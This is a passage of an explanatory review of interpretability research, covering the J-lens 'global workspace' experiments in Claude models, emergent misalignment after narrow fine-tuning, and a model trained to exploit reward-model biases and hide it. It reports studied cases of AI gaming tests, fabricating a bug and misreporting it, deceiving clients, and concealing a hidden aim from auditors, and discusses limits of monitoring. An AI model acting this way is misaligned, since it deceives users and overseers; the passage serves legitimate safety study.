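Scaling the two components to equal length makes the contrast between 59% and 5% harder to interpret. The J-space component has 6.5% of the vector's squared length, so it has about a quarter of the vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), while the remainder has about 97%. The scaling therefore makes the J-space component almost four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it naturally is. The experiment is good evidence that J-space directions influence reports far more than the remainder does at equal length, but weaker evidence about how much each component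 contributes at its natural strength.

The same split gave a similar result in the implanted-thought experiment, a harder test because the edit comes well before the answer. The non-J-space components led to few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

Sonnet 4.5 can also bring a concept into its J-space when told to, as it did with citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. But much of this effect seems to be priming. In tasks like that one, mentioning the concept put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant lowered the rate, but telling it not to think about the concept barely did.

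### Swapping a step in the middle of reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and then recall its legs. The word "spider" appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer, but the J-lens shows it in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. To replace it with "ant", the researchers work out how much of each J-lens vector the state contains and exchange the two amounts. If the state has 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", the edit is

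h′ = h − 4v(spider) + 4v(ant)

After this swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping in a random replacement from the same category made the answer matching the replacement the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal first and uses it to find the number. This is evidence against another explanation for these results, that the vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8" and the swap edits the answer directly.

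Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a subtler version in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which collects three invited responses to the paper. The representation of Paris might be roughly that of France plus a general "capital city" direction. A model could then work out "something French" and "a capital" in parallel and add them, with no intermediate step. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for the Claude models, because swapping the intermediate concept, France, was much more effective in the middle layers than swapping Paris. If both expressed the same general Frenchness, the two swaps should work about equally well.

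Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether reasoning depends mainly on the J-space component, as reporting seems to. For 90 questions, they found a representation of each intermediate concept by averaging over prompts that implied it in different ways, without using the J-lens. The J-space component accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, but in only 6% when they kept the concept's J-space coordinates fixed. The remainder therefore matters, but mostly because later layers convert it into J-space content.

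Other swaps changed the model's choice of strategy. In one test, the prompt listed past choices between A and B, most recently A, and told the model that the outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping them reversed the choice in both versions. Nanda finds this case especially convincing because the model has no obvious reason to represent a plan at the full stop ending a user's message unless it uses that plan later.

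If many processes share a representation, changing it should change the answers to many kinds of question. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were barely visible in the J-lens before the swap, so the model may represent small numbers in a form that the J-lens vectors for number words don't match.

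### Tasks that do not follow the swap

If the J-space is a special format and not simply where the model stores its knowledge, some tasks should use the same information without using the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a passage in Spanish, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" over the question's tokens.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
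|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

In the fifth task, the researchers inserted a French sentence, which the model still noticed after the swap. Across the eight passages, answers in the first four tasks followed the swap on nearly every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. Yet the name of the language appeared in J-lens readouts about equally often in all the tasks, so a monitor that saw "Spanish" in the readout could not have told whether the model was using it.

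One weakness is that the edit covered only the question, so attention could still retrieve the Spanish words when the model continued the passage. However, the same words were available when the model named the language, and its answer still followed the swap.

A test on line length avoids this weakness because the researchers made the swap at every position. They showed the model text broken into lines of roughly equal width, and swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties. The swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when it was asked for the length of a line, and from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of that number. But when the model continued the text, it broke the line in the same place as before. Numbers were almost entirely absent from the J-lens readouts in the continuation task, although the model needed to track the width. The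 count entered the J-space when the model was asked about it, and did so even more strongly when the model was asked for its first letter.

The role of a J-space state can also depend on the layer. In their part of the invited commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggested a test that sets deliberate control against habit. The model read a sentence that hinted at a country, such as a mention of croissants and the Louvre, and had either to name that country or to name a different one. Ablating "France" in late layers made the model less likely to say it in either case. Ablating it in earlier layers barely affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it had to name a different one. In these earlier layers, the representation seems to help the model hold back an answer.

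### Removing the most active J-space contents

In a broader experiment, the researchers ablated the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token position across a band of layers. They spared the vectors for any token that the unedited model ranked among its ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would not simply block the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary, describes this as deleting the J-space "entirely", which overstates how much was removed.

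The heaviest ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions from near-perfect to almost zero. Most next-word predictions on ordinary text changed far less. In a set of 14 tasks, the model could still classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical, extract answers from a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It performed well below an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on translation, summaries, sonnets, analogies, simple ciphers and open-ended trivia questions.

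The model's performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold intermediate results the model would otherwise hold internally. If so, a model's written reasoning reveals more of its computation to a monitor when the model has to write down its steps to solve the problem.

The tasks don't divide neatly into flexible and automatic. Anthropic lists the recall of simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, but trivia questions were among the tasks the model got worse at. Many of the tasks it could still do let it choose from options or copy from a text, while many of those it got worse at required it to produce the content itself. That difference may explain some of the results as well as flexibility does.

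Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition. The account is testable only if researchers can predict which tasks will fail before they run the ablation, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet do this for an arbitrary task.

### Training on reflections the model never gives

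If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it behaves there, even if nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training, which they applied to Haiku 4.5 in four steps:

1. They took 10,000 task prompts, let the model work on each, and stopped it at a random turn.
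2. They added a question that asked it to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do now.
3. They gave the model 20 principles from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone.

In one example, the model silenced a failing test by replacing a function's contents with a single line that returned "False", and the reflection described this as deceptive. The training never rewarded or demonstrated better behaviour on the task itself.

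The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. They gave it 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one by editing the code. The model had to continue as that agent and write a progress summary. Another model graded each summary from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. After training, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more active in the J-lens readouts before the model began its summary.

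To test whether these concepts caused the improvement, the researchers ablated the J-lens vectors of 176 words related to ethics and reflection. The trained model's score rose from 0.07 to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. The gap between the two models shrank from 0.18 to 0.03, so most of the improvement depended on these vectors.

The result was weaker on a second benchmark of 100 role-plays, in which the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to earn higher fees. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Ablating 63 related words raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's to 0.48. The gap between the two models fell only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the improvement remained after the ablation.

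Nanda likes the technique but considers it weak evidence for the J-space account, because other theories of how language models work could also have motivated it. That seems right about the change in behaviour, since training a model to write about honesty in a situation might well make it more honest there, wherever the relevant states are. The ablation is more specific to the account, but Nanda is generally doubtful about experiments that ablate a vector and then let the model write freely. Removing the vector for a word makes the model less likely to write that word, and the missing word may affect the rest of the text. A model that can't easily write "honestly" or "truth" may be less likely to begin a confession, even if it reasons as before.

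### What the lens can miss

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has no vector for a concept whose name takes several tokens. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built vectors for whole words from passages in which the word was about to appear. Swapping the whole-word vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not. However, the whole-word vectors sometimes skip to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

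The tokens in the vocabulary also don't match concepts one to one. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, note in their commentary that "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may all have separate tokens, though a model might need only one representation of a dog. It might also need separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on, which no token distinguishes. They treat the J-space as an approximation of the representations the model actually uses, so the number of active J-lens vectors may be a poor estimate of the number of concepts.

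The J-lens can reveal different states in a model with a different vocabulary. Nanda and two collaborators applied it to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases. Tokens meaning "what does this mean" tended to appear when a sentence was ambiguous. Given the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," Qwen normally recognised the joke, but in one example where the researchers steered away from these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. But ablating the directions for these tokens had little effect, so Qwen may not normally rely on them.

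Two independent groups have tried the method on open models, with mixed results. *J-Space* applied a pre-computed lens to Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a similar prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. This reproduces the readout but not the swap, so it shows only that the concept is decodable.

Nanda's group computed a lens for Qwen from only 25 passages and reproduced several results, including swaps of concepts across languages, a weak effect on verbal reports and moderate control over what the model represents internally. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says could be due to experimental error or a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda's alternative explanation, that France and Paris are simply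 related directions, predicts this pattern. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and still considers the core claims reproduced. The evidence for internal reasoning steps is therefore much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

Another limit of the lens is that processing outside the J-space can affect behaviour without appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens in safety audits, to examine models trained to have hidden goals, and to look for objections that a model doesn't voice, but they don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a misaligned model. If training reinforces a harmful behaviour often enough, the behaviour might become as automatic as breaking a line at the right width and not appear in the readout.

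### Is the J-space a global workspace?

The paper's title refers to a theory of the human brain. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that many specialised processes work in parallel without our awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Dehaene, Naccache and the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on neurons with long connections across the brain. The paper compares language models to this theory in how information becomes available for speech and reasoning, and Anthropic does not claim that Claude feels anything.

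Dehaene and Naccache call the work "a landmark in consciousness research". They see close parallels with the brain's workspace in the way J-space contents are available for report, serve many tasks and make up a small part of all processing. They consider it important that this arrangement emerged in training without anyone designing it. But they note that the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back and keep a thought active, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers once per token. A transformer can continue a line of thought past a single pass only by attending to earlier positions and reading what it has already written.

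In the brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either triggers a sudden, widespread response or fades. Dehaene and Naccache pointed out that an early draft of the paper had not shown this in the model, and the final version includes a test. The researchers fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In early layers, the internal state reflected these proportions. From about 38% of the way through the network, it was close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. This resembles the brain's all-or-nothing response, but Dehaene and Naccache still don't consider the parallel fully demonstrated.

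A workspace should also have limited capacity. The twenty-five active vectors outnumber the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, but many of the vectors are related. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. With a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared after the model had read only the first few. The model was apparently representing the category through its members. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

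Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that people can conflate when they use the word "workspace". The weakest, for which they consider the evidence strong, is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and where it goes. The strongest is that this stream connects specialised modules, as the original theory requires. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that such modules exist.

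Some of the evidence for a single stream comes from attention heads, the units within an attention step that copy information between positions. The researchers switched off the 1% of heads in the middle layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. The model then reported an implanted thought 9% of the time, down from 54%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

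Butlin and colleagues regard this as the right kind of evidence but find it inconclusive because the heads were chosen by average scores, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space, or carry it imprecisely. They also warn that J-lens vectors may seem unusually influential partly because the method selects for influence. If the accessible representations use many separate routes, the swap results would remain valid, but researchers would have less reason to expect that what they learn about one concept, such as a country, holds for another, such as an intention to deceive.

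## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Training Haiku 4.5 to write reflections made it more honest in tasks that the training never demonstrated. The effects of harmful training can spread in the same way. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a small dataset) to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting maliciously or deceptively towards the people the model is supposed to help.

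Researchers disagree about what inside the model produces this new disposition. Some think the training strengthens a bad character that the model could already represent. Others think the harmful behaviour spreads to prompts that the model represents as similar to the training data.

### The insecure-code experiment

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python task and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The user never asks for insecure code, and the assistant never mentions the flaw.

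The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the team had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley's team picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the better estimate.

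Neither of two control datasets made models broadly misaligned. One contained secure code, and the other contained nearly the same insecure code, but with the user saying it was for a security course. The second control suggests that the flaws themselves matter less than what they imply about an assistant that inserts them unasked. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on the educational version still write insecure code about as often as those trained on the original, so the two insecure datasets taught the same narrow habit.

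The models in the educational control are not as free of misalignment as they first appeared. *Inoculation Prompting* also found that they gave some misaligned answers when told "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", although the original model did not. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the educational versions were misaligned slightly more often (4.5–8.0%) than the insecure ones (1.8–5.2%).

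Model size may explain part of this. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment also appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill the training was meant to teach. In later experiments, training smaller models on harmful advice caused misalignment more effectively than training them on code. Measured rates of misalignment are uncertain, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which they shifted substantially when the same answers were scored with different judges or thresholds.

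### Searching GPT-4o for a cause

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI first showed, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that training on code is not necessary to cause broad misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect answers in any one field, but not after training on correct ones. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten quick ways to get money, and its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

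To find out what had changed internally, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector h from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and aᵢ is how active that feature is. The dictionary had 2.1 million features, but only 64 could be active at any one token. This restriction pushes each feature to specialise, often in something a person can recognise. Unlike the J-lens, which has one direction per token, a sparse autoencoder learns its directions from activations.

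Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o as it was before post-training. They expected the relevant features to have formed by then. They used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran 44 test prompts through both versions and recorded the average activity of every feature.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen, averaging over several misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
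3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect had only the tenth-largest rise. It responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in web text, such as war criminals and fictional villains, and to chat jailbreaks in which the user asks a model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

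Steering towards the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI reports that this almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

The rise in this feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. It was visible when only 5% of the training examples were wrong and the misalignment score was still zero. The score did not rise until between 25% and 75% of the examples were wrong, depending on the field. The feature might therefore give developers an early warning, at least for a problem they already know how to look for.

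Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. In Gemma 3 27B, steering the original model with a single feature for harmful jailbreak personas produced a rate of 62%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering with the most effective feature produced a rate of only 16%.

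Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 features each, chosen at random from those whose activity had risen most. These produced misalignment rates of 0.2% or less on average, compared with 2% to 5% for features the team had picked by their meaning. Only about one in five of the picked features caused misalignment, and how much a feature's activity rose did not predict its effect. Most of the changes fine-tuning makes inside a model therefore seem to have little to do with the misalignment.

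In Wang and colleagues' explanation, a model learns from web text to represent many kinds of character. If fine-tuning then rewards bad answers about cars, strengthening a character who gives bad answers makes every training example more likely at once. The same character also gives bad advice on other subjects, such as recommending bank robbery. A model could in principle learn to give bad advice only about cars, but *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an argument that training settles on the broad solution because it is more stable and fits the data better for a given amount of change to the model.

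### The weakened assistant feature

The first search looked only at features that became more active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on those that became less active. The feature whose activity fell most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, responds to instructional, explanatory web text. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns. Steering the model towards it makes answers clear and practical, and steering away makes them whimsical.

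Restoring this feature brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models, and incoherence stayed below 1%. Every other feature that reduced misalignment also made the answers less coherent.

Many of the features that could repair a misaligned model did little to make the original model misaligned when researchers steered away from them. OpenAI concludes that persona features drive misalignment while assistant features protect against it. This could work if, for example, a model gives a harmful answer whenever the activity T of the toxic feature exceeds the activity A of the assistant feature.

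| Model | T | A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | Harmless |
| Original, assistant feature removed | 0 | 0 | Harmless |
| Original, toxic feature raised | 3 | 2 | Harmful |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 0 | Harmful |
| Fine-tuned, assistant feature restored | 1 | 2 | Harmless |

The numbers are invented, and real models have many such features, but the pattern matches OpenAI's results.

Vetter and colleagues found protective features in open models too. In models trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for statements about the assistant's role cut Llama 3.1 8B's misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%, and strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut Gemma 2 9B's rate from 27.5% to 1.3%. These results show that strengthening these features can suppress misalignment, but not that losing them caused it. The same limitation applies to the "calm" edits that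 stopped blackmail.

### Where the characters come from

If fine-tuning strengthens characters that already exist, researchers should be able to find them in the model beforehand. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for traits such as "evil" appear very early in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. It also reports that early versions of these directions can usually still steer the finished model.

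To investigate what kind of text gave rise to these features, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that cause misalignment. The top documents included fan pages about villains, accounts of coercion and cynical opinion pieces. This shows what the features respond to, but it only suggests where they came from, because the models' training data are secret.

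Vetter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on these documents did not make the models coherently misaligned, even after the team turned the documents into answers to matching questions. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents, training Gemma 3 27B on them produced rates of up to 10.4%, with fewer than a tenth of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents produced a rate of 4.0% in Gemma 3. The villainous content therefore contributes, but so does something about the form or the machine-written style. Vetter and colleagues raise the possibility that the training may attach an existing character to the assistant's role rather than teach a new one.

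Nadaf's experiment gives the most direct evidence that something already in the model is needed. Nadaf gave the Qwen model the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the change in speaker. Before any harmful training, Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from these differences.

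Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrowly harmful data while removing those directions from its activations throughout training. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, and nearly all its answers were still coherent.

However, removing the directions during training also stopped the model from showing the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so the edit may have prevented it from learning to play any reckless adviser. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, misalignment fell by about a third. The remaining misalignment may depend on other states, or the later edit may have been too weak.

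### The case against a change of persona

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that talk of an evil persona makes an ordinary process sound mysterious. On their account, the effect of fine-tuning on a model's response to a prompt depends on how close the prompt is to the training data in the original model's activations.

They ran the training prompts through the original model, recorded the activations at the last token of each, and averaged them to get a centre μ. The distance of a test prompt with activation h is

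d = 1 − (h·μ) / (‖h‖ ‖μ‖)

which is 0 if h and μ point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers to 822 test prompts for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. In other words, the further a prompt was from the training data before training, the less harmful the answer tended to be afterwards. For the same models without the harmful training, it was only −0.07.

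This is impressive for a measure that uses only the original model, but it probably overstates how well one can predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20. They also report the layer with the best correlation, although many layers gave similar results. Prompts close to the advice datasets, but not those close to the insecure code dataset, also tended to be open-ended, which complicates the result because open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, independently found that activations from before fine-tuning can predict alignment scores after it.

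Li and colleagues show that the form of the training data affects how much misalignment it produces. They rewrote bad medical advice as code that returned the same advice, and insecure code as advice. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average, even though the content was the same. Form should matter less if the training worked only by revealing what sort of character the assistant is.

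Li and colleagues' most direct challenge is to the idea of a common misalignment direction. Anna Soligo and colleagues had earlier found nearly the same direction in models trained on different kinds of bad advice. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice in Olmo 3.1 32B, where the cosine similarity averaged 0.77, but between medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. The directions therefore transfer between some datasets, but no single direction seems to work for all of them.

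Finally, they compared fine-tuned models with models that were told to be evil or shown eight evil answers first. If fine-tuning amounts to a change of character, all three groups should behave alike. On a broader set of prompts, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 for fine-tuning on insecure code, −0.08 for the evil instruction and +0.43 for the examples.

The averages do not show how widely the models differed. With the evil instruction, the correlation was +0.69 in Gemma 3 27B and −0.66 in Olmo, where fine-tuning produced about the same correlation (−0.65). The comparison is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning differs from an evil instruction in some models, but not that it does so in general.

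Distance also fails to predict the effects of small wording changes. Adding a random token to the end of a question can change how harmful the answers are, but these changes barely correlated with distance in the three models tested (−0.06 to −0.12). Li and colleagues obtained correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 by fitting a direction v so that (h − μ)·v predicts harmfulness. Fitting v requires scores from the fine-tuned model, so this method can't predict harmfulness before training.

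### Shared attention heads and collapsed characters

Two further studies complicate the choice between these accounts. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. For each of 368 attention heads, they copied the head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's state towards misalignment. They then ranked the heads by the size of this shift. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the top fives were random, they would have an average of about 0.001 heads in common (5³/368²).

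They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model.

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The misalignment rates come from only nine prompts, but the heads clearly contribute to the effect, most of all after the finance and sports training. However, all three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues agree that advice datasets produce similar directions. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained on insecure code relies on the same heads.

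In their 2026 conference paper *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente suggest that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They had GPT-4o and three other large models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing various characters. After the models were fine-tuned on insecure code, their answers varied 55% more between characters, well outside the range of 13 other leading models, and consistency within a single character fell by 65%. Fine-tuning on secure code barely changed the variation between characters and caused a smaller drop in consistency.

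With no role to play, the insecure models rated almost everything near the top of the scale, whereas the original models answered quite differently when playing toxic characters. This supports Li and colleagues' claim that a fine-tuned model is not simply acting as a villain. But as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* notes, training could both strengthen dark characters and blur the differences between characters. The evidence comes only from the models' answers, so it can't show which internal states are responsible.

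### Where the accounts conflict and how to separate them

The two accounts are largely compatible. Distance predicts which prompts will bring out harmful answers, while persona features may explain what produces those answers. Results from Dubiński and colleagues fit both. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison and the rest ordinary. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. As the distance account predicts, prompts close to the harmful data brought out the misalignment, but the misaligned answers went beyond poisonous recipes. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts.

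This also gives developers less reason to trust quick repairs. Wang and colleagues removed almost all measured misalignment from the insecure-code model with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that similarly rapid recovery in its own experiments came largely from differences in response length. Dubiński and colleagues found that even after training on 10,000 examples of helpful chat, a model was still misaligned when prompts resembled the coding data.

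A test prompt's distance from the training requests can't fully explain whether the model behaves badly on it. Wang and colleagues' secure and insecure datasets contain the same coding requests, so each test prompt is equally far from the centre of the requests in both. Yet only the insecure answers caused misalignment. Something about the answers must determine whether misalignment arises at all, and a character is one candidate.

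The findings conflict on insecure code. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in models trained on code as well as in those trained on advice, while Li and colleagues found nearly unrelated directions for the two kinds of training. The two studies used different models and methods. Li and colleagues derived their directions from a model's average activations on different answers, so the directions may reflect differences in style and content as well as misalignment. Applying both methods to the same models would show how much of the conflict is real.

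A stronger test would hold the persona and assistant features at their original levels while a fine-tuned model answers. At each token, researchers would run the original model on the same text, read the activity of each chosen feature in both models, and correct the fine-tuned model's state:

h′ = h + Σᵢ (aᵢ(original) − aᵢ(fine-tuned)) dᵢ

Researchers could test the persona account by correcting the persona features in models trained on the same harmful content, written once as advice and once as code, and then using test prompts at many distances from the training data. If these features produce the misalignment, correcting them should reduce it to near zero at every distance and in both formats. If misalignment remains on prompts close to the training data, and distance still predicts it, the training must also work through changes specific to the dataset. The correction might also work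 for advice but fail for code, in which case the persona account would hold for only some datasets.

None of these studies ran this test. It would need random features as a control, and a negative result would be less conclusive than a positive one, because a sparse autoencoder reproduces only part of a model's state and could miss a feature that matters. On present evidence, persona and assistant features probably account for much of the effect of training on bad advice, as both the steering results and the shared heads suggest. For insecure code, the evidence comes mainly from GPT-4o, whose weights are closed to outside researchers.

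## Trained dispositions that ordinary outputs do not show

After training on recipes that included some poisoned fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but it could give them when prompted about a fishing trip. A disposition can stay hidden because nobody supplies its trigger. It can also be active all the time but hidden, if it produces the same output as a harmless one. For example, suppose one coding model does what its user intends and another does whatever its grader will score highly. As long as the grader rewards what the user intends, both write the same code.

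### A model trained to please biased reward models

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. For chat models the grader is often a reward model, a separate model that estimates how highly people would rate an answer. Reward models make mistakes, and in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit these mistakes.

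Researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on some of these biases and to conceal this. The finished model also acted on biases that were described in the documents but never rewarded in training. This suggests that it had learned a general tendency to seek high scores from reward models, rather than just separate habits. A user who asked for banana bread would get a recipe with chocolate in it and have no reason to suspect this tendency.

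Marks and colleagues then gave the model to four teams who didn't know what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden aim. They searched the training data, examined internal features with sparse autoencoders, and tried to get the model to reveal the aim. The fourth team, which had only API access and no training data, did not find it. Training had taught the model to conceal the aim when writing the assistant's replies, but the model could reveal it when auditors had it write the user's side of the conversation.

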